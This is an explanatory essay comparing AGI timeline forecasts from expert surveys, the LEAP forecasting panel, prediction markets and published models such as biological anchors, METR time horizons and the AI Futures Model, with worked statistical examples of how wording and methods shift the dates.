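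Adamczewski found that the HLMI result, which gives the earlier date, had received far more coverage than the FAOL result. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, the first announcement of the 2022 round, AI Impacts gave only the HLMI date as its headline result, and admitted in the same sentence that leaving out the FAOL answers biased that result.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski worked from the 2023 answers and made different choices at four points. He combined the HLMI and FAOL answers instead of reporting them separately, and he displayed the range of individual responses around the combined curve. He also replaced the gamma curves with a more flexible family, and the mean with the median. AI Impacts compares the results:

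| Method | Question | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original | FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski | both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL where the paper has 2116.)

A flexible curve can pass through all three of a respondent's points, so there is no fitting error to minimise. If a respondent said 90% within 100 years, the fitted curve also gives 90% at 100 years.

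If a third person with the same kind of curve and a median at the end of 2050 joins the two respondents with medians of 2030 and 2090, the mean of the three curves reaches 50% in late 2043. The median curve takes the middle of the three probabilities in each year, which here is always the third person's, so it reaches 50% at the end of 2050. The mean reaches 50% earlier because the first respondent's probability is already close to 100% by the 2040s, which raises the average.

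Extreme answers also stretch the far end of an averaged curve. The averaged curve for full automation reaches 80% in 2843 because some respondents gave it little chance of arriving for centuries, or at all, and their answers count fully in the mean. The date is not anyone's considered forecast. With the median, such doubts don't affect the 80% point as long as enough other respondents are confident. Adamczewski's curve takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, while the original HLMI curve takes 79 and the FAOL curve 792.

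Both ways of averaging are reasonable. The mean, with its long tails, suits a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right curve. The median is safer if she suspects that many of the extreme answers are careless, and some appear to be, since 196 people gave falling probabilities. But it describes the middle of the group, so it can make a divided profession look as if it agreed. This is a good reason to show the spread of individual answers next to the median, which Adamczewski considers one of his most important changes.

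The combined median of 2073 is 26 years later than the famous 2047. Most of the difference probably comes from including the FAOL answers, since the midpoint between the two original medians is 2078 or 2079. The changes to fitting and averaging seem to matter more for the 20% and 80% dates, but the table shows only the combined result of all the changes, so we can't separate their effects. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that open-source code accompanied the report, and readers can use it to try other combinations.

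### Who is asked and who answers

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys that invited more than 20,000 people. But if the 85% who did not respond would on average have given HLMI a 35% chance by 2047, instead of the respondents' 50%, the figure for everyone invited would be about 37% (0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 35%).

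More respondents would not fix nonresponse bias. The 2023 round had about four times as many respondents as the previous one, which gives a more precise estimate of what the average participant thinks but does not measure the views of people who didn't take part.

Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found none big enough to affect the results much. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits that could be compared, but it can't rule out that, within each group, people who find AGI a silly topic closed the questionnaire.

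At least one person, Thomas Dietterich, declined a survey invitation after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected that many of them took the perspective of people worried about existential risk. A vague invitation can't prevent that kind of refusal, because it happens after the person has seen the questions. One refusal doesn't show how many others there were, though, or that those who refused would have given later dates.

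The mix of respondents also affects a survey's dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Employers may matter too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI research done by AI would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference, but they suggest that a sample of conference authors will lean towards the academic view if company researchers publish less. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employer's prospects.

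People outside AI research can expect AGI even sooner. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. These respondents have less technical knowledge of AI than ESPAI's, and an "AGI-like" system is easier to achieve than machines that beat people at every task, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

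*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the 475 respondents to an AAAI survey in March 2025 thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this as evidence for long timelines, but the question didn't ask when AGI would arrive. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2035 if she thinks somebody will find the missing ideas in time. To infer a date from her answer, we would also need to know how soon she expects those ideas and how far current methods will have come by then.

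The same caution applies to surveys about policy. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher might favour this because she expects AGI in three years or because she thinks present systems already do too much harm, so her support reveals little about when she expects AGI.

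## How forecasting panels and prediction markets differ from surveys

AI Impacts collected each respondent's answers once, paid everyone the same regardless of accuracy, and set no procedure for deciding when HLMI has arrived. Forecasting panels and prediction markets try to address all three limitations. A panel puts questions to the same people repeatedly and asks for their reasons. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price shows roughly how likely they think it is. Rewarding accuracy also requires resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened.

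The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people can forecast better, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. FRI sends the panel five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years.

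### Who sits on LEAP

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. AI Impacts invited only people who had written AI papers, whereas FRI looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult.

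FRI's lists for the four groups grew to 4,013 people, of whom 280 completed a survey. That is about 7%, compared with 15% for the 2023 ESPAI, perhaps because FRI asked for a monthly commitment. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of the invitees but 28% of the respondents. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents.

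FRI corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and Murphy and colleagues found that the correction barely changed the results. As with ESPAI, though, the people who answered could still differ from others in their group.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The number of experts completing a survey still fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and then by another 4%.

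### What repeated answers and reasons add

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panellists to rate the effect they expected AI to have on society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. FRI repeated the question in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026), the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, among those who answered both times.

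Because the same people answered both times, the rise can't have come from a change in who responded. Tracking individuals also reveals changes that the average hides, since 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by as much.

On many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess, which makes it possible to separate two sources of spread:

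total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The spread in experts' answers reflects both each expert's own uncertainty, shown by the width of the range they give, and disagreement between experts. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individuals' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

Panellists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in those waves, with more than 600,000 written by experts and superforecasters. Such explanations can show what event a forecaster had in mind. If AI Impacts had collected explanations from everyone who gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, it might know why the two dates are so far apart.

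### Who decides whether a forecast came true

FRI settles questions using published data or independent research where it can. If there are no data, it plans to ask the panellists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value.

Written criteria help settle whether a forecast has come true when something close to the predicted event happens. In Wave 9, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order did not count because the models were already on the market. Without the word "initial", people could have disagreed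 about whether the forecast had come true.

Careful wording doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. FRI had to discard an earlier question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters read it in opposite ways.

### LEAP's forecast of AGI

In Wave 8, FRI defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
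- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than the person. A system that cost $200 an hour to do the work of a $40-an-hour accountant would still qualify. But the definition requires a high level of skill, and a single office occupation that AI can't master would delay AGI under this definition. A system that its developer keeps for internal use doesn't count. In a footnote, FRI summarises the definition as beating "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

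No statistical agency will report that these conditions have been met, so FRI has the panel decide. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that AGI exists, and the year they expect this if it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

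The dates assume that the panel will agree at some point this century. To remove that assumption, multiply each probability by 80%:

| By | Chance, if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives a median of about 2057. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore puts their median about seven years too early.

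Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists put the chance that AGI arrives this century at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 80% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives overall chances for 2050 of 47.5%, 64% and 10%, with a median of 47.5%. FRI could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

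LEAP's date of around 2057 is about ten years later than ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work. This may be partly because LEAP's forecasters had to allow for wars and bans, while ESPAI respondents were told to set these aside for the HLMI question. FRI also used the median answer instead of averaging forecasters' full probability curves.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since published two more waves without a new AGI date. Wave 9 covered risks. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits such as longer lives, according to FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

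### The dispute over the scenario question

FRI had already used the panel as a judge in Wave 1. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would, at that point, choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". FRI's white paper misreported this expected share of members as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

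Yarrow Bouchard spotted the mistake, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out what follows from it. A panellist could have answered any of three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

FRI asked what share of the panel would choose rapid progress. It described the question in a footnote as if it asked for the probability that the panel would choose rapid progress, and reported the answers in the main text as the probability of rapid progress.

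An example adapted from titotal's shows how much the answers can differ. A panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, so the average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is her best answer under FRI's scoring, which penalises the square of the error. If FRI penalised the size of the error rather than its square, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

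A panellist who made the same assumptions about the panel and answered 23%, the published figure, would think rapid progress has a probability of only about 4%. A panellist who misread the question, as at least one superforecaster admits doing, might mean exactly 23%. Nobody can tell from the answers who misread the question, so readers can learn little from the published figure about how likely experts think rapid progress is.

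FRI corrected the white paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, to state that the average expert predicts 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Ezra Karger of FRI defended the design by arguing that FRI can score a forecast of the panel's verdict but not a personal opinion about what counts as rapid. He also pointed out that the paper's five main findings are based on many other questions. titotal accepts both points but would first ask experts directly for the probability of rapid progress, then add questions that FRI can score. That seems right, since most readers want to know that probability, even though it is unscored.

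Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that load dishwashers, and forecasters elsewhere did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panellists who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but the descriptions may have nudged them towards predicting faster progress.

The AGI question in Wave 8 is better, because panellists gave a real probability. However, it is the probability that a panel will judge that AGI exists, and the panel could be wrong. Suppose a panellist thinks the majority has a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it exists and a 5% chance of declaring it by mistake if it doesn't. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2050, she should answer 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39%, which is almost the same. If she thinks there is a 5% chance by 2030, she should answer about 9%.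 These forecasts can therefore overstate how likely panellists think AGI is by very early dates, while leaving the median date almost unchanged.

Good Judgment, the company through which FRI recruits its superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's blog post on Wave 5 left out qualifications that are in the full report. The post was about when AI will out-forecast superforecasters, a question in which Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its advice to check the full report is sound.

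### Percentages and odds

FRI also ran the experiment on extinction odds that Grace and colleagues cite. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave it as odds of "1 in" some number, after seeing the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed graduates alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The graduates who answered were members of the public, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to an article Bridget Williams wrote with FRI.

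The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which caused the effect. Readers raised this in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's experts and superforecasters, but another reader pointed out that even an effect a thousand times smaller would be very large.

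The danger is much smaller for AGI dates. The answer format won't lead someone who thinks AGI has about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 to write "1 in 2 million". The 17-year gap between the two forms of ESPAI's question better shows how far wording can move a date. The odds experiment is more relevant to figures like the median expert's estimate in Wave 9 of a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow.

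### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus users submit probabilities without trading. The site combines these forecasts, and scores them once the outcome is known. Two of its questions have become standard sources for AGI dates.

The easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A single system must pass a Turing test by convincing judges that it is human, score at least 90% on a set of common-sense language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn to explore all of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

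*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has harder criteria:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it.
- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, with no subject below 75%.
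- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In 2020, the median forecast for this harder question was about 50 years. Sarma and colleagues report that it had fallen to five years by 2025. It has since moved in both directions.

| Date of the forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
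| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| about June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| by October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| early December 2026 | April 2030 | |

The current median on Metaculus, 15 April 2030, is only 11 days later than the February 2025 median, but in between it was three years later. Someone who read one article quoting the site in early 2025 and another quoting it this December would see nearly the same date and miss that change. The date for weakly general AI also moved back and forth, from October 2027 in October 2025 to June 2028 on Metaculus about eight months later, then to September 2027 by this October.

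Metaculus users' greater optimism doesn't explain all of the 27-year gap between their forecast and that of LEAP's experts. Part of the gap comes from timing, because LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, when the Metaculus median was still about 2033. The events also differ. Apart from the robot, the Metaculus criteria are tests with fixed pass marks, and a system could pass them all without outperforming the best tenth of lawyers at most of what lawyers do. The two groups also disagree about how likely it is that AGI will never come. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave only a 1.7% chance that their event would not happen before the last week of 2199, while LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel won't recognise AGI this century.

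Specific criteria can make a forecast depend on details that have little to do with general ability. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market where people bet play money, the probability was 29% in March 2025. One trader bet against it because of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and the rule that one system must do everything. AI companies have little reason to train a leading model on an Atari game, so a forecast date for weakly general AI partly reflects when someone is expected to do so. Vague criteria also cause problems. The same market was to resolve by agreement among "industry experts", and another user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased.

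### Distant rewards and thin markets

Suppose a contract pays $100 if AGI exists by the end of 2050. At 4% interest, $100 in 24 years is worth $39 today, so a trader who thinks the chance is 50% should pay no more than about $19.50. A reader who treated that price as a probability would conclude that traders think the chance is about 20%. The market could fix this by paying interest on the money it holds.

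Traders in a prediction market have little reason to correct a wrong price if the contract won't settle for decades. Suppose a contract costs $40 and pays $100 in 25 years if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who is sure the true chance is 50% would expect $50 back, a return of about 0.9% a year. On a one-year contract, the same ten-point error would offer a return of 25%. The trader might also doubt that money will be worth as much after AGI, or that anyone will be around to pay her.

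Points and prizes give people who doubt that AGI will arrive less reason to take part than people who expect it soon. The Metaculus question on general AI closes on 24 December 2199. A user who expects AGI by 2030 may learn her score within a few years, but one who doubts that it will ever arrive can't be rewarded for that in her lifetime. If fewer sceptics take part as a result, the median may be earlier than it would otherwise be.

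FRI's 2022 tournament gives some evidence that distant deadlines affect what people say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made forecasts that were especially extreme for the long range but not for the short range. It suggests that people look harder for confirming evidence when the result is less likely to embarrass them. Sincere views about distant dangers could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the distant deadlines were the cause.

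One remedy is to reward people immediately for accurately predicting what other forecasters will say. FRI is testing several such methods, though it used none in LEAP's first three waves. These methods encourage effort, but they also reward agreement with a group that may be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Under such a method, some of them would have lost money for misjudging their colleagues, regardless of whether they were right about AI.

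Another remedy is to ask questions that resolve soon and give more weight to the forecasters who do best on them. In Wave 8, for example, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The forecasters with the best general record may not do best on these early questions. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts had. Murphy and colleagues also warn that large prizes for the top few can tempt forecasters to exaggerate, because a bold guess is more likely than a cautious one to come first.

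Another problem with markets is that a small bet can move the price a lot when few people trade. In a common design, a program holds a stock of "yes" and "no" tickets, each of which pays $1 if it proves right. The price of "yes" in dollars is the share of tickets in the stock that are "no", so with 100 of each it is 50 cents. When a trader spends $50 on "yes", the program adds 50 tickets of each kind to the stock, then gives the trader enough "yes" tickets, about 83, to bring the product of the two numbers back to what it was before the trade. That leaves 67 "yes" and 150 "no", so the price rises to 69 cents. With 10,000 of each in stock, the same $50 would raise it by a quarter of a cent.

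Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, had 23 traders and an expected date of 2036. That date is a mean, so a few bets on dates near 2100 would make it later than the median. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had seven traders, who gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not want to call the system that meets the Metaculus criteria AGI. One person with a strong opinion could have moved either number a long way. In a busy market, other traders would profit by moving it back, but on these questions they might have to wait decades for their winnings.

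## How published models turn evidence into dates

A panel's median or a market's price shows what a group believes, but outsiders can't break it down into the assumptions behind it. A published model consists of inputs, equations and an output, so anyone who doubts an input can change it and run the equations again. Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can then find out which input they disagree about. The resulting date may still be wrong, because many of the inputs are opinions too.

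Models of AGI's arrival differ mainly in what they extrapolate. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model extrapolates computing power, while forecasts based on METR's time horizon extrapolate the length of tasks AI can finish. The AI Futures Model starts from the time horizon and adds the effect of AI on AI research.

### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on transformative AI, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with the abilities of a human brain, and then the year when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

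If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, then growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. A program that learned as efficiently as a child would need no more than that. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations, which developers might have to match if training were as wasteful as natural selection. Most of her other estimates, or "anchors", fell between these two, such as the number of operations needed to train a neural network the size of a brain. She gave each anchor a weight (5% for the human lifetime, 10% for evolution) and combined them into a probability distribution for the number of operations required.

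Developers get closer to meeting that requirement as chips get cheaper, spending on them rises, and better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters combine these three trends as "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives Cotra's median date as 2050.

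The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute is assumed to grow. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times the effective compute of the largest system of 2020. Reaching that level would take about 17 years if effective compute grows fourfold a year, and about nine if it grows thirteenfold.

Cotra's growth rates turned out to be too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, whereas METR assumed in a 2026 model that this now happens about every five months. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model, which estimates the requirement in the same way, originally gave 2040 as well. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

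The biological part is harder to check. GPT-4 was not AGI, although its training used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times the figure for a human lifetime. That counts against the simplest anchor, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

In a 2021 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010. The AI Futures Project judges the record of such forecasts more favorably, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s, while most of their contemporaries would have given much later dates.

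One reply to Yudkowsky is that the anchors work better as an upper limit on the arrival date than as a best guess. If even a wasteful training method would become affordable by 2050, a more efficient one could only bring the date forward. This defence is fair as long as the wasteful method would work, but we can't tell from biology whether it would.

### METR's time horizon

By 2025, forecasters could measure AI systems directly instead of comparing them with brains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and the system often finishes much sooner.

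METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times. Each AI system then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

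p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

The two horizons can be far apart. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Other reasonable types of curve would raise the 80% figure by up to 100% for recent models, because occasional failures on very easy tasks strongly affect METR's usual curve.

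### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the date when it reaches a required length is

t* = t₀ + d × log₂(H*/H₀)

where H₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀, H* is the required horizon and d is the time it takes to double.

Suppose the best model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in spring 2026, and the milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon must then grow 645-fold, which takes about 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives 37 months later, in mid-2029. If each takes seven months, it arrives in autumn 2031.

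The one-year requirement comes from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. It is his median estimate of the 80% horizon at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that he lowered it from three years in early 2026 because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going back to three years would add 1.6 doublings, or 6 to 11 months.

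METR's newest figure changes the starting point of the forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives results from a larger set of tasks, some much longer than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If those 40 hours are an 80% horizon, 5.6 doublings remain and the date is July 2028. If they are a 50% horizon, the figure METR usually puts first, and the 80% horizon is a tenth as long, as it roughly was for Opus 4.6, nine doublings remain and the date is July 2029. The second reading seems more likely, and it leaves the forecast unchanged at mid-2029.

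| Starting 80% horizon | Required 80% horizon | Date if a doubling takes 4 months | Date if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, spring 2026 | 2,000 hours | mid-2029 | autumn 2031 |
| 3.1 hours, spring 2026 | 6,000 hours | late 2029 | late summer 2032 |
| 4 hours, November 2026 | 2,000 hours | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2,000 hours | autumn 2028 | early 2030 |

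The projected date depends on the logarithm of the starting horizon, so even large errors in that horizon have a limited effect. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The ends of that interval differ by more than a factor of twelve, but if the horizon doubles every four months, the resulting dates differ by only about 15 months.

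An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling still to come. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the faster trend, forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to companies rapidly raising the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and that share can't rise indefinitely. If the report of a 3.6-month doubling time is right, the slowdown hadn't started by this November.

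Doublings of the time horizon may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the early growth in the horizon. But the best models' horizons had passed 30 minutes well before the end of 2025 and kept growing at least as fast, so the easier early doublings can't explain the recent pace.

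### The AI Futures Model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Its timelines model drew criticism, and in December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model.

A simple extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its past pace. The AI Futures Model allows for slower growth in chips and staff, which would delay AGI, and for AI speeding up AI research, which would bring it forward. It has three stages:

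1. **Automating coding.** METR's trend, adjusted for these effects, gives the date of an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff.
2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher and can do all the work of AI research.
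3. **Self-improvement.** AI improves itself until it reaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of computing power. Along the way it becomes a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the model's milestones, this one is closest to AGI as most people define it.

The program runs the calculation many times, drawing different values for the uncertain inputs, to produce a range of dates. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

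The feedback from AI to AI research is easier to follow in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Thomas Kwa rebuilt the idea with 8 parameters instead of 33. If AI does a share f of the research tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the remainder, and the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed of this work, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Algorithms then improve at the rate

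S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute, and β (unrelated to the β in METR's curve) determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which raises f and so speeds up research again. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

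### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

In many runs of the original AI 2027 model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. In a 2025 critique, titotal argued that choosing a curve that reaches infinity largely determined the answer and had little support in the historical data. METR's own comparison supports the claim about the data, since steady exponential growth fitted models released between 2019 and early 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity.

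The AI Futures Project replies that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the curve has to bend upwards eventually. That is a good argument that doublings will speed up at some point, but it doesn't show that they already are, or by how much. The newer model still needs a number for the speed-up. Kwa found that changing this number can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely from a measure as loosely defined as the time horizon.

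In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor had. Most of the shift came from changes to the equations that model research automation, and less came from new evidence about AI. Users of a model may therefore learn as much from changing its equations as from changing its inputs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

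One of the guesses in these models used to be how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the speedup. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

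METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores and has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

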